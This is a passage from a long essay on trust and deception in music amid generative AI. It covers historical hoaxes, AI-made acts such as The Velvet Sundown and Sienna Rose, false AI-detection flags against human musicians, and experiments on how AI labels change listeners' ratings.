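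Vocaloid is software that sings whatever notes and words a user enters, and its virtual singers have large followings. A dispute in China shows that these fans can care who made the music even when nobody could mistake the voice for a live singer. After a song for the virtual singer Luo Tianyi became popular in 2026, people accused its creator, 乐小君, of having AI arrange it. According to *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the creator answered with a 24-minute video showing the project files, and the accusers apologised. Using AI for the arrangement would have broken a commitment to listeners that using a synthetic voice did not.

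### Five older cases

Listeners can be deceived about who performed the music, who composed it, how it was made or whether the artist exists. Well-known cases from before generative AI combine these deceptions in different ways.

Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan, who appeared as Milli Vanilli, won the Grammy for best new artist in 1990. That November their producer, Frank Farian, admitted that other people had sung on the records. The Grammys took back the award, and a legal settlement let buyers claim refunds. People objected that the men on the cover hadn't sung, even though both men were real and the records were well made by human singers.

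But hiding a singer doesn't always cause such an uproar. Martha Wash sang the hook of C+C Music Factory's "Gonna Make You Sweat (Everybody Dance Now)" (1990), but the group kept her out of sight, as Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* mentions, and another woman mimed her part in the video. Wash sued, and most people now remember this as a wrong to her rather than to the public. Perhaps that is because club audiences didn't expect to know who was singing, while Milli Vanilli had asked fans to admire them as singers.

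Joyce Hatto was an English pianist who had stopped giving concerts. In her last years her husband, William Barrington-Coupe, issued over a hundred CDs under her name, and critics marvelled that a woman so ill could play so much so well. In 2007, the year after she died, a listener put one of the discs into a computer, which identified it as a recording by László Simon. Barrington-Coupe had copied other pianists' CDs, sometimes altering the speed slightly. The conductor named on the concertos seems never to have existed. The discovery didn't change the recordings, and real pianists had played them, but the achievement critics had praised depended on one person having played them all.

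Mamoru Samuragochi became famous in Japan as a deaf composer and the son of Hiroshima survivors. In 2014 Takashi Niigaki, a music teacher, revealed that he had written Samuragochi's works for 18 years. He also said that Samuragochi could hear, and Samuragochi later admitted that some of his hearing had returned. The record company withdrew the CDs, and promoters cancelled concerts.

This is the older case closest to prompting, because Samuragochi gave Niigaki a written plan for how the symphony should unfold. The plan was much more detailed than A's one line about a lost dog, yet hardly anyone thought it made Samuragochi the composer. But he had also lied about his hearing, so we can't tell how much of the anger was about the ghostwriting.

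The violinist Fritz Kreisler misled people in the other direction, by crediting his own compositions to others. For about thirty years he played pieces he attributed to Pugnani, Couperin and other early composers, which he said he had found in old manuscripts. In 1935 he told a *New York Times* critic that he had written them himself. He explained that he had needed material for recitals and thought it tactless to fill the programme with his own name. The English critic Ernest Newman was indignant, but most people seem to have been amused, and violinists still play the pieces. Kreisler had taken less credit than he deserved, and the playing that people admired was his own.

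In the fifth case, the credited artists don't exist. In 2022 the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* found that about twenty musicians had recorded music for Spotify under more than 500 invented names. It counted 830 fake artists in all, 495 of them on Spotify's own playlists. In 2024 the journalist Liz Pelly reported that Spotify staff had promoted cheaply commissioned tracks of this kind under a programme called Perfect Fit Content. Spotify has denied creating fake artists and says that listeners want background music.

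People were angry mostly at Spotify, and on behalf of the musicians these tracks displaced. A listener who slept through a playlist had not relied on the pianist being the person named on screen, so using a false name broke no commitment that mattered to them. Listeners who thought Spotify chose tracks for their quality have a better complaint. On Nguyen's account, a playlist editor who chooses tracks because they are cheap is like a curator who takes bribes.

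| Case | False about the performer | False about the composer | False about how it was made | Artist invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milli Vanilli | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hatto | Yes | No | Yes, copied discs | Only the conductor |
| Samuragochi | No | Yes | Yes, his deafness | No |
| Kreisler | No | Yes | Yes, the manuscripts | No |
| Spotify's commissioned tracks | In name | In name | No | Yes |

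People seem to have been angriest when the false claim was about what they had admired, such as a voice, a feat of playing or a triumph over deafness. This fits Hawley's account, since they had relied on those claims and not on others. The number of lies doesn't predict the reaction, since Kreisler told more than Milli Vanilli did and audiences forgave him. But five famous cases can't prove much, because hoaxes that listeners didn't mind tend to be forgotten.

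All five also involved human musicians, so people could credit Niigaki or Simon afterwards, as fans of the Archies could credit Ron Dante. An entirely AI-generated act with invented members can be false in all four ways at once.

### The Velvet Sundown

The Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify in June 2025 with two albums of 1970s-style folk rock, released fifteen days apart. Its profile named members including "vocalist and mellotron sorcerer Gabe Farrow" and a guitarist called Lennie West, according to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025). The makers also published pictures of the members, which people suspected were AI-generated.

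When journalists began to ask questions, an account in the band's name insisted that the band never used AI, claiming "Every chord, every lyric, every mistake — HUMAN" (quoted by Tangermann in *"Indie Rock Band" That's Clearly Using AI*). The denial probably didn't come from the band's makers. A man calling himself Andrew Frelon told Bullshit Hunting, in *A Free OSINT Lesson*, that he had started posting as the band on 29 June because its real makers were silent and he thought it would be funny. He wrote several of the posts with ChatGPT, and many journalists sent him questions.

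In early July, Velvet Sundown's makers rewrote their Spotify profile to describe a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction" (Euronews, 2025). They also called it an "ongoing artistic provocation", according to The Star's *'We're AI,' popular indie rock band Velvet Sundown admits* (2025), which describes the online discussion as ferocious.

The betrayal argument applies to the makers even without Frelon's denial. By naming a singer and a guitarist, they claimed that people sang and played, and anyone who believed this relied on a commitment that the makers broke. Still, plenty of people kept listening, or started out of curiosity. By September the best-known song had over 3 million plays on Spotify, according to UPM (2025), a Spanish university's blog, though that total doesn't show how many earlier fans stopped listening.

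There is some basis for defending The Velvet Sundown as a provocation, because artists have long used fakes to make a point. Maistrello (2021), in *On fraudulence in art*, describes how the painter Luca Giordano made a false Bassano to impress Charles II of Spain with his skill. The philosopher Stanley Cavell held that the danger of fraud, and hence the need for trust, is essential to the experience of art. Maistrello replies that fraud can be one of an artist's resources. But once people knew the truth about Giordano's picture, they could admire him for it. The Velvet Sundown's makers confessed only after days of speculation, and their project mainly demonstrated how easily a generator could pass for a band.

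### Sienna Rose and IngaRose

Nobody has admitted to being behind Sienna Rose. Between September and December 2025, whoever runs the project uploaded at least 45 songs. The pictures first showed a white, red-haired singer-songwriter, then a brunette, and then a Black R&B singer. The R&B songs succeeded, and the other two versions disappeared from most services. By January 2026, Sienna Rose had more than three million monthly listeners, and the Spotify profile described an anonymous neo-soul singer.

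Suspicion spread after the actress and singer Selena Gomez used one of the songs in a post about the Golden Globes. Deezer said it was certain the act was AI-generated. Gomez removed the song, and TikTok users posted videos about their disappointment, pointing out teeth that merged and hair that moved oddly in the supposed singer's clips. The act had never performed live and didn't answer interview requests.

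An anonymous artist promises listeners less than one with a biography, so nobody can fairly complain that an anonymous singer didn't give her name. But calling her a singer still implies that somebody sang. The changes of appearance make matters worse because they suggest that the people behind the project tried out different identities to see which would sell, which is the market research that Nguyen considers insincere. Listeners who felt close to a Black woman singing about love had reason to complain about the persona as well as the voice.

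IngaRose, another R&B act with no singer behind it, is a harder case because its makers disclosed part of the truth. Its song "Celebrate Me" came out on 31 March 2026. People used it in over 300,000 TikTok videos, and by 17 April it was the best-selling song on iTunes in the United States and worldwide. On the act's Instagram profile, its makers promised "Human written lyrics, Real stories" and said "Stems & arrangement refined using Suno". (Stems are the separate parts of a recording, such as the vocal or drums.) Journalists have linked the act to a producer in South Carolina, based on similar methods and releases rather than a public admission.

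Anyone who read that profile could hardly say that the makers hid their use of AI. But "refined" suggests that people had recorded something for Suno to polish, when there was no singer. The makers also promised real stories. If a person did write the lyrics from experience, fans who found comfort in them were right to think that somebody had meant the words. If not, the makers deceived them about what they valued.

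It is hard to judge how listeners responded. The sales suggest many people either didn't know or didn't mind, but critics alleged that bots or bulk purchases had pushed the song up the chart, and it did much worse on streaming services. Many buyers had probably heard it only in a TikTok video, where they wouldn't have seen the Instagram profile.

The British producers Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue, known as HAVEN., fall between these cases. They had a viral dance hit in 2025 with what sounded like a woman's voice. The A.V. Club's *The only thing worse than bad AI music is good AI music* reports that Walker had sung it himself and used Suno to make his voice unrecognisable. Major streaming services took the song down. Randy Travis's producers had also used AI to turn one singer's voice into another's, but they did it openly and with Travis's consent. Club audiences accept heavily altered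 vocals, so Walker's method alone would be a weak reason to feel betrayed. The song caused more trouble because many people thought the voice was the singer Jorja Smith's.

Journalists also sometimes help create the false belief. When people suspected an act called Slime Dot of being AI, *GQ* ran an article promoted as "debunking the AI rumors". According to 404 Media, the magazine later added a note admitting that Slime Dot was an AI avatar, but insisting that the talent behind the music was undeniable. That may be true, but it doesn't help readers who trusted the magazine to check whether the artist was real.

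### Songs under a real musician's name

In July 2025 a fan wrote to the British folk singer Emily Portman to congratulate her on her new album, but she hadn't released one since 2022. Someone had put an AI-generated album called *Orca* on her pages on Spotify, Apple Music and other services, with song titles that she said resembled her own, according to AFP's *'Easiest scam in the world'* (2025).

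The fan's trust in Portman was reasonable, and Portman hadn't broken it. The impostor deceived the fan but had never had her trust. In terms of the Ikea example, the fan also had some reason to blame the streaming services. They present an artist's page as a list of that artist's music, which looks like an implicit commitment to check that it is, or at least to let the artist check.

Other fakes have been less convincing. Fans of the British metal band Architects noticed a song called "Ashes of the Kingdom" on the band's Spotify page, and according to Louder, the vocal sounded nothing like the band's singer. A report carried by Michigan Public (2025) says a fake song on the page of the indie band Here We Go Magic wouldn't fool any fan of the singer, Luke Temple. Dormant bands make good targets because they may not be watching their pages, and even a few plays on each page earn some money.

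These fans knew the music well enough to reject the fakes. People new to a band don't know its music that well, and may conclude from a fake that the band's recent work is poor. An impostor can therefore damage trust in a musician's competence even when nobody asks who made the song.

The AI act Broken Avenue used its own name but, according to Music Feeds' *AI Metalcore ‘Band’ Broken Avenue Busted Ripping Off Knocked Loose*, sounded like a blend of several existing metal bands. It had more than 129,000 monthly listeners. Human bands often copy each other's styles, so the resemblance alone doesn't deceive anyone. If listeners have a complaint, it is that they thought they were hearing a human band.

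### Honest musicians under suspicion

In August 2026, *The Verge* reported on electronic musicians who investigate other musicians for hidden AI use (*Musicians-turned-detectives are hunting for AI grifters*). Some of the people they investigate had denied using AI until public scrutiny forced them to admit it. Reddit users also keep a list of suspected AI musicians. *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (Gomez Sarmiento, 2026) describes wider quarrels about authenticity that year, in which people called an indie favourite a "psyop".

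The suspicion has some basis. Houghton (2026) reports in *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap* that SubmitHub, which helps musicians send songs to playlist curators, analysed a million tracks and said 38 percent contained AI, though 31 percent of creators denied it. But those figures come from SubmitHub's own detector, so some of those creators may have been telling the truth.

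SubmitHub's detector has made mistakes. In June 2026 the German musician André Grafert, who records as Coloured Tears, released 23 covers of songs by the Swedish electronic group Twice a Man. He says he used no generative AI, but the detector flagged all 23. A publicity company then tested the group's own recordings from 1982 to 1986. 凤凰网's article reports that the detector flagged the YouTube versions of seven songs but cleared the Spotify versions of the same seven. Those seven flags were certainly wrong, because nobody could have made the songs with a generator in the 1980s. SubmitHub blamed the poor sound quality of the YouTube files.

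The same is true of a 2016 song that the Chinese service QQ Music marked as AI. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, reports that electronic music attracts the most false alarms, along with genres such as darkwave and post-punk that use drum machines, synthesisers and altered voices. Those musicians face suspicion for sounds their genres adopted decades before Suno existed.

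A false accusation of using AI can block a musician's release. In April 2026 the distributor TuneCore accused the American metal band Zao of using generative AI on its record *Pillars*. The band posted a picture of its recording session and pointed out the audible breaths and uncorrected drumming. "If we were using AI it did its job poorly," the members wrote in a statement quoted in Metal Anarchy's *Zao* (2026). They couldn't reach a person at TuneCore who would explain the decision and considered releasing the record only on vinyl, according to VICE. TuneCore relented after the band complained publicly.

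The Jamaican singer Papa Michigan was less fortunate. Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026) describes how TuneCore flagged one song on his album *So Many Roads*, and he responded with a video showing the studio and the musicians who had played on it. He appealed and asked for a person to review the decision, but eventually left the song off so that the album could come out in August. Outsiders can't confirm that he and Zao used no AI, but both offered far more evidence than TuneCore made public.

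Listeners can make the same mistake without any software. Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than thirty years' experience, remade a song he had first released in 2010 and asked 210 strangers to rate it. About 10 percent of the responses mentioned AI, and some doubted that the song was his. He was used to hearing that people disliked his music, but found it much worse to be told he hadn't made it.

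Zao could defend themselves by pointing to their mistakes, which a musician who works alone with software and corrects every note can't do. If mistakes become the accepted proof that a person made a record, honest musicians will have a reason to leave them in whether or not they improve the music. On Nguyen's account, that would be a small loss of sincerity, because the musicians would be leaving mistakes in to avoid suspicion and not to make the music sound better.

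Suspicion also spreads to unfamiliar musicians whom nobody has accused, and it lowers what a listener would pay for their albums. Abrahams and Kemp make a similar point about Hollywood. Audiences know that a studio manager might have changed a film for commercial reasons, so they trust all studio films a little less, even those no manager changed.

Collins and Vidmar Jovanović, in *Trust in the Artist and the Audience*, argue that a good audience member starts by assuming that a work has something worth finding. They consider blind faith a vice, but also habitual suspicion, because people who listen for faults are less likely to notice what is good. Someone who listens to a new song mainly for signs of AI will probably miss what the songwriter was doing. But after the Sienna Rose case, it would also be unwise to assume that every artist's photograph shows a real singer.

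Hawley's account allows listeners to withhold both trust and distrust from an unfamiliar name and simply enjoy the song, without supposing that anyone has promised them anything. Listeners who do this accuse nobody and can't be betrayed. Their neutrality does very little harm to a musician with a catchy chorus. It does much more harm to a newcomer whose music makes sense only on the fifth hearing, because few people will play a song five times unless they trust that somebody put something in it for them to find.

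## What listeners do when told that music is by AI

If trust affects how closely people listen, telling them that a song is by AI should change how they respond. Psychologists have tested this for about a decade by looking for a label effect, which is the change in a listener's response when researchers play the same music but change what they say about its maker.

### The same sound under two labels

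To test whether people mind that A's song about a lost dog is AI-generated, researchers could play it to everybody, tell a random half of them that a Nashville songwriter made it, and tell the other half that it came from Suno. Both halves hear the same song, so any difference in their ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the label. Asking people whether they prefer A's song or a country song that a person wrote and sang would be a weaker test, because most might prefer the human song just for its better tune or clearer mix.

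*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people respond to AI music, many of which compare different pieces. In one, 88 people watched videos with soundtracks by a composer or by AI, and their pupils widened more during the AI soundtracks. But the soundtracks were different pieces and the human one was more familiar, so we can't tell whether AI contributed to the difference. In another, 283 people tried to name the emotion in 32 instrumental pieces, half of them generated by Suno. They recognised ecstasy, rage and terror more accurately in the human pieces, but not grief. This result reflects how well one version of Suno conveyed these emotions, and a later version may do better. We can't learn from it how people react when told that a piece is AI-generated.

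Experiments that present the same music as AI-made or human-made also have limits. If the ratings differ, the AI label may have lowered them or the human label may have raised them, and finding out requires a third group that sees no label. Some participants don't believe the label. Those who hear music under both labels may also guess what the researchers are looking for and adjust their ratings.

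### Classical music, dance music and pop

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees mention a 2016 experiment in which listeners rated string quartet pieces by human and computer composers, all played by musicians. The experiment found no significant bias against the computer. Later experiments have often found such a bias, but not for all kinds of music.

For *AI composer bias* (2023), Shank, Stefanik and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,359 people before Suno or Udio opened to the public. Humans had composed all the music. In the first study, listeners guessed whether each excerpt was by a human or an AI. They were more likely to attribute electronic music to AI, and they liked the excerpts they attributed to AI less. Disliking an excerpt may have led them to attribute it to AI, rather than the reverse, so the researchers assigned the labels themselves in later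 experiments. With electronic music, the label made no difference to liking. With classical excerpts that sounded human, people liked the music less when they thought an AI had composed it. The researchers suggest that electronic music already sounds like something an AI might make, so the label adds little to what people already assume.

Ansani, Koehler and colleagues (2025), in *AI Performer Bias*, looked at performers instead of composers. They showed 120 people videos of three classical piano pieces, each in two versions with identical audio. In one version a professional pianist pretended to play, and in the other the piano seemed to play by itself under the control of an AI. People rated the pianist's version as more likeable, more engaging and of higher quality, and some described musical differences that didn't exist. Musical training made no significant difference to the effect,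 but attitudes to AI did. The weakness of this experiment is that the versions differed in what people saw as well as in who they believed was playing. Even people who have no objection to AI may enjoy watching a pianist more than watching a piano on its own.

Stammer and colleagues used two AI generators, Suno and Stable Audio, to make 76 instrumental clips in 15 styles, from bossa nova to doom metal. They gave each of their 178 participants one of three descriptions, then had them rate 18 clips.

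| What the researchers said about the clips | Liking (1 to 5) | Emotional intensity (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI composed them | 2.88 | 23.4 |
| They come from film soundtracks | 3.18 | 28.8 |
| Some are by AI and some by people | 2.87 | 21.9 |

The soundtrack group liked the same clips 0.30 points more than the AI group did. However, the third group's ratings were almost identical to the AI group's, so perhaps the soundtrack label raised liking and the AI label had no effect. The soundtrack label also suggests that a film-maker thought the clip was good enough to use, not just that a person wrote it. But the third group isn't a neutral comparison, because its members knew any clip might be by AI and had to guess which ones were.

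When the researchers accounted for differences between listeners, including their attitudes to AI, the gap fell to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = .071). If the label made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that attitudes to AI largely explain the original gap. That seems too strong, because about two thirds of the gap remained, and random assignment should have spread people who dislike AI fairly evenly between the groups. The second analysis also allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others, which makes any estimate from 178 people less certain. The results are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of 0.43 points for the soundtrack label.

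People who felt positive about AI liked the clips more whatever the researchers had told them, even when they thought the clips were film music. Perhaps they are more open to unfamiliar electronic sounds, or perhaps less positive listeners suspected that the soundtracks were by AI. The choice of generator mattered more than any label. People liked the Suno clips 0.59 points more than the Stable Audio ones, roughly twice the original gap between the labels.

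Studies of pop and dance music have found that labelling a song as AI-generated lowers listeners' ratings little or not at all. He and Sun describe an experiment by Chia, Hartanto and Tong (2025), who played 64 people eight AI-generated pop songs and labelled each at random as the work of an AI or a human. The label made no difference to most ratings, and the songs labelled as AI scored higher for positive emotion. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* reports that the participants were students in Singapore. With only 64 people, the researchers could easily have missed a small drop in ratings, and because they took several measures, the higher score for positive emotion may be due to chance. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, in the online magazine ProMarket, report a 2024 experiment with electronic dance music. Telling people that the songs were AI-generated didn't lower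 their ratings, whether or not the songs had vocals.

The largest recent experiment also found no significant effect, although the researchers had predicted one. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) played three singer-songwriter pop songs to 400 people in Britain and the United States, choosing songs with Norwegian lyrics so that the words wouldn't influence listeners. Half the participants read that the songs were by human musicians and half that they were by AI models. With the plainest descriptions, people who thought the songs were by AI liked them 4.1 points less on a 100-point scale. But the margin of error runs from 10.1 points less to 1.9 points more, so this is weak evidence that the label has no effect. It mainly shows that any effect on these songs is unlikely to be very large.

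These results suggest that an AI label often lowers liking for classical music, but does so much less reliably for pop and electronic music. This fits what people can usually assume about who made a release in each genre. Stammer and colleagues also cite evidence of bias among people who play Irish folk music, where tradition matters a great deal. In their own experiment, however, they found no sign that the label's effect varied with genre. They used only about five clips in each style, which is too few to rule out differences, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with many songs from each genre.

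### What people feel while listening

People's opinion of a song can differ from how much it moves them, so researchers also ask about emotions. He and Sun describe two experiments by Dunham, van Kleef and Stamkou (2025), with 50 and 372 people, in which everyone heard the same music and the researchers varied only its supposed origin. People who believed it came from an AI appreciated it less and reported weaker emotions. They also showed less activity in the parasympathetic nervous system, which slows the heart and calms the body. The effects were stronger among those who think only humans can be creative.

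Dunham and colleagues interpret the drop in parasympathetic activity as a sign that people felt threatened. That is possible, but it also drops when people concentrate, and someone who has just heard that an AI made a piece may be listening hard for evidence of it. The measurements show that the label can affect people's bodies as well as their opinions, but not which feeling caused the effect.

Other experiments have found effects on some emotional measures but not others. In Ansani and colleagues' study, people rated the emotion in the pianist's version as more positive, but did not clearly give it higher ratings for arousal (how stirred up they felt). In 2022, Agudo and colleagues played about 250 people a piece of music and attributed it to either an AI or a human. The AI label lowered their opinion of the piece's quality and of the creator's sensitivity, but did not significantly change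 how much emotion they reported.

To explain results like these, He and Sun propose that music affects people by two routes. Tempo, loudness and harmony act on the emotions fairly directly, while beliefs about the maker influence more considered judgements, such as those of quality. An AI label would therefore change people's judgements more reliably than their immediate feelings. This fits many of the experiments, but it is best treated as a hypothesis for now because some studies in the review contradict it. Dunham and colleagues found changes in the body as well as in appreciation, and in the Singapore experiment the label changed reported emotion but not liking.

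Listeners' beliefs about who made the music may also affect whether they think about another mind at all. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which brain areas involved in understanding other people responded differently depending on whether listeners believed a human or a computer had composed the music. Consistent with this, Wu and Holmes found that listeners imagine slightly fewer stories when they think a piece is by AI.

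Fleckenstein and colleagues also asked people how connected they felt to the music. This is close to the connection that Detweiler and colleagues expected to weaken, though a listener can feel connected to music without feeling any tie to the person who made it. People who thought the songs were by AI scored 2.3 points lower out of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Whether people can tell without a label

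Labels matter most if people can't hear the difference for themselves. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, tested this as part of a September 2024 experiment. They gave the same written briefs to Suno and to a producer at Myndstream, a company that makes music for relaxation and wellbeing. Each made one calm instrumental piece and one upbeat one. A third of the 152 participants got accurate labels, a third got swapped labels, and the rest had to work out which piece was which.

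Without labels, 57 percent of people correctly identified the upbeat pieces, but only 14 percent correctly identified the calm ones, which is far worse than guessing. About 80 percent thought the producer's calm piece was by AI, and 76 percent thought Suno's was by a human. People clearly had ideas about what AI music sounds like, but these were wrong for calm music.

The labels also affected which piece people preferred.

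| Labels | Preferred Suno's calm piece | Preferred Suno's upbeat piece |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 41% | 37% |
| Swapped | 72% | 50% |
| None | 69% | 39% |

Swapping the labels changes what people believe about both pieces in a pair, so it should have a larger effect than relabelling one piece. Even so, the difference of 31 percentage points for the calm pair is big. In the group without labels, 32 of the 34 people who preferred Suno's calm piece thought a person had composed it.

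The participants also said which piece was better at calming or energising them, and the labels made no significant difference to their answers. The producer's pieces did better in each group. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri suggest that this reflects the music's real origin. But the study used only one pair of each kind, so the result could just mean that this producer's upbeat piece was more energising than the first one Suno returned, which the researchers used. Ray Chaudhuri is listed as working at Myndstream, which had an interest in its own music doing well.

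Musical training doesn't seem to help much. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) asked 71 people with musical training whether each of 18 short melodies was written by a composer, generated by an AI trained on that composer's work, or generated by the AI and then revised by the composer. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The listeners recognised 45 percent of the composer's own melodies and did no better than chance on the others. The melodies had no singer or band, so listeners had fewer clues than they would with a full recording.

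Chang and Jing's listeners also gave higher ratings to melodies they attributed to a person, even among the melodies that the AI had produced. Stammer and colleagues found that the more human a clip seemed to the group that had to guess, the better people liked it, with a very strong correlation of 0.78 across the 76 clips. But these listeners decided for themselves who had made the music, so the results have the same weakness as Shank and colleagues' first study. A clumsy transition between sections, for example, could make a clip seem both worse and less human.

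The most widely quoted blind test is from a 2025 survey that Ipsos ran for Deezer. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri cite its main result, that 97 percent of 9,000 people couldn't tell AI-generated music from human music. Each person heard three tracks, two of them wholly generated, and failed if they misjudged even one. Someone tossing a coin for each track would fail 87.5 percent of the time, so people did worse than chance. Presumably the generated tracks sounded human to many of them, or some preferred not to guess.

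The test was too short to measure any one person's ability. Someone who is right about 70 percent of tracks would still fail it about two times in three (1 − 0.7³ = 0.66). The result shows that people are easily fooled by some generated tracks, but not that 97 percent of people have no ability to recognise AI music.

In the same survey, 52 percent of people said that not being able to tell the difference made them uncomfortable, and 80 percent wanted clear labels on music made entirely by AI. Deezer, which commissioned the survey, had already started labelling such tracks, so it stood to gain from this answer. Labels may also have seemed more necessary to people if they answered after learning how they had done in the test. Still, the sponsor's interest and the order of the questions probably don't account for all of such a large majority.

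### Enjoying a song but not sharing it

People say they dislike AI music more than their ratings of it suggest. *Liking Without Endorsing* (Edelblum and Poe, 2026) investigated this gap in a pilot study and three experiments. People expected to enjoy AI-generated songs less than human ones, but the difference became much smaller once they had listened. According to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), 88 percent said they preferred human-made music in the abstract, but within 60 seconds of hearing a song, people rated it just as highly whether it was labeled AI or human.

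Even so, they remained 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse the AI music by replaying it, sharing it or looking up the artist. Poe's explanation is that people like it but "just don't want to be seen liking it". That could explain why they don't share a song, but not why they don't want to replay it, which they can do in private. Perhaps they disapprove of AI music on principle and don't want to support it. Some participants in Stammer and colleagues' experiment said that AI music exploits musicians or puts them out of work, objections that have nothing to do with how a clip sounds. Or perhaps people doubt they would find anything new in an AI song on a second hearing.

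These answers are also hypothetical. Friedrichsen and colleagues came closer to real behaviour by measuring how much people would pay to hear a song. In their second 2024 experiment, people heard AI-generated and human-made pop and dance songs, and the researchers told only some listeners which were which. On average, people were keener to hear the AI songs again than the human ones, though the songs also differed in other ways. When listeners learned that a song was AI-generated, they became less keen to replay it and less willing to pay for it. Most of this drop came from pop listeners.

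The results for pop may depend on what researchers ask. Students in Singapore rated pop songs about as highly when they thought an AI had made them, but the pop listeners in Friedrichsen and colleagues' study wanted to pay less. Both results could hold if people judge a song mainly by how it sounds but decide whether to support it partly by who will benefit.

Music seems to differ from writing in this respect. National Affairs' *Selling advice* summarises 16 experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, in which 27,491 people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it. This penalty persisted when the researchers tried several ways of reducing it. Edelblum and Poe also found that the penalty for AI writing remained after people had read it. They think music works on the emotions so directly that people pay less attention to who made it. But they compared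 songs with poems, which consist entirely of words that somebody is supposed to have meant. Researchers could test their explanation by comparing songs with instrumental music, since listeners should care more about the maker when there are lyrics to interpret.

General attitudes have meanwhile become more hostile, at least in one survey. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that the entertainment data company Luminate found net interest in the use of AI in music fell from −13 percent in May 2025 to −20 percent in November, meaning that people with a negative view outnumbered those with a positive one by a wider margin. About a third had no strong feelings either way. When Friedrichsen and colleagues surveyed people in 2018 and 2021, most were not averse to AI-generated music. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so they can't show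 how far opinion has moved. The people who answered in 2018 were also imagining something that hardly anyone had heard. The early label experiments have a similar limitation, because an AI label in 2022 suggested a technical curiosity, while listeners today may associate it with fake singers and lost jobs.

### What disclosure does to a composer's reputation

The experiments so far asked people to judge the music. Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI*, describes two experiments, run with Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent, that asked people to judge the creator instead. In the first, everyone heard the same short piece, presented as part of a video game soundtrack. Some participants read that it was by the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer, and others that it was by a first-year music student. Some in each group also read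 that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology".

The mention of AI damaged both composers' reputations and made both seem less competent, despite Zimmer's fame. (The real Zimmer has said that he wouldn't use AI to compose, according to FIU News' *AI may boost productivity* (2026).) But people assumed that Zimmer had relied on AI less than the student had, even though the description was the same in both cases. In effect, they imagined Zimmer as someone like C, who has a system add the strings, and the student as someone closer to A.

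A vague credit such as "made with AI" therefore leaves people to guess how much the musician did, and they seem to assume that famous musicians did more. An unknown songwriter who wrote everything but the string part might do better with a credit that says so. The researchers didn't test this, because they never varied how much of the work the AI had done.

In the second experiment, people judged an advertising employee with a strong reputation for creativity. Saying that AI had helped with the creative work damaged that reputation. Using AI only for administrative jobs, such as scheduling meetings, also damaged it, but less. Employees who said they avoided AI because creative work should come from their own minds gained no benefit over those who said nothing. Musicians may be different, because advertising staff don't usually face accusations of being AI-generated, whereas a band like Zao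 had good reason to insist that it had played its own record.

McGuire reports a similar pattern from three experiments and a survey in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*. People rated creative work by a human and an AI about as highly as work by two humans, but they thought less of creators who had worked with an AI, partly because they assumed those creators had put in less effort. So a musician can lose standing for working with AI even when people like the song just as much.

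These results give musicians a reason to keep quiet about using AI, at least in the short term. But none of these experiments included a musician who hid the use of AI and then got caught. The people behind Sienna Rose built a large audience before suspicion spread, but some listeners were disappointed afterwards. Whether silence benefits musicians depends on how likely discovery is and how much worse people react to a discovery than to an admission, and Carnevale and colleagues measured neither.

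### Liking a song and trusting a musician

None of the experiments on liking measures trust in a musician. The participants heard a few minutes of music by strangers who had made no commitment to them, and they usually learned about the AI before they listened. Nobody had let them down, so liking the piece less doesn't show that they lost trust, and liking it just as much doesn't show that they would forgive a singer who had lied to them. A fan can still love a song after losing all trust in the person who released it, or trust a musician completely and find their songs dull.

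At the end of their experiment, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri told the group with swapped labels that the labels had been false, and asked whether this changed people's opinions of the music. Of the 50 people, 29 said no, 17 said yes and 4 gave mixed answers. But this was a much milder breach of trust than learning that your favourite singer doesn't exist. The researchers had warned everyone that some labels might be wrong, and participants had only ranked two relaxation tracks, with false claims about composers nobody had heard of.

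Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment is more relevant, because it also varied how the makers had behaved. Each participant heard one song by a maker who had done something good, one by a maker who had done something bad and one by a neutral maker. One of the bad musicians, for instance, had bullied and exploited young artists who came for guidance. People liked the songs of badly behaved makers 7.2 points less than those of neutral ones, felt 6.9 points less connected to the music and were less moved by it. Good behaviour did not raise ratings. Bad behaviour had much the same effect whether the maker was an AI model or a human.

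Beliefs about a maker's character can therefore change how people experience the same recording. If listeners think that inventing a singer is a serious wrong, learning that a singer was invented could spoil the song for them even if they have nothing against AI. But the musician in the example had abused people, which is much worse than lying in a Spotify profile, and the experiment didn't include anyone who had lied about the music. Its results are a reason to expect that deception matters, but they don't show how much.

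*The transparency dilemma* concludes that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI, in tasks ranging from communications to artistry. Musicians who disclose using AI may therefore lose listeners' trust, but trusting someone to do a piece of work is different from trusting a singer you have followed for years. A longtime fan may accept an explanation from the singer that they wouldn't accept from a stranger, or may take the disclosure harder.

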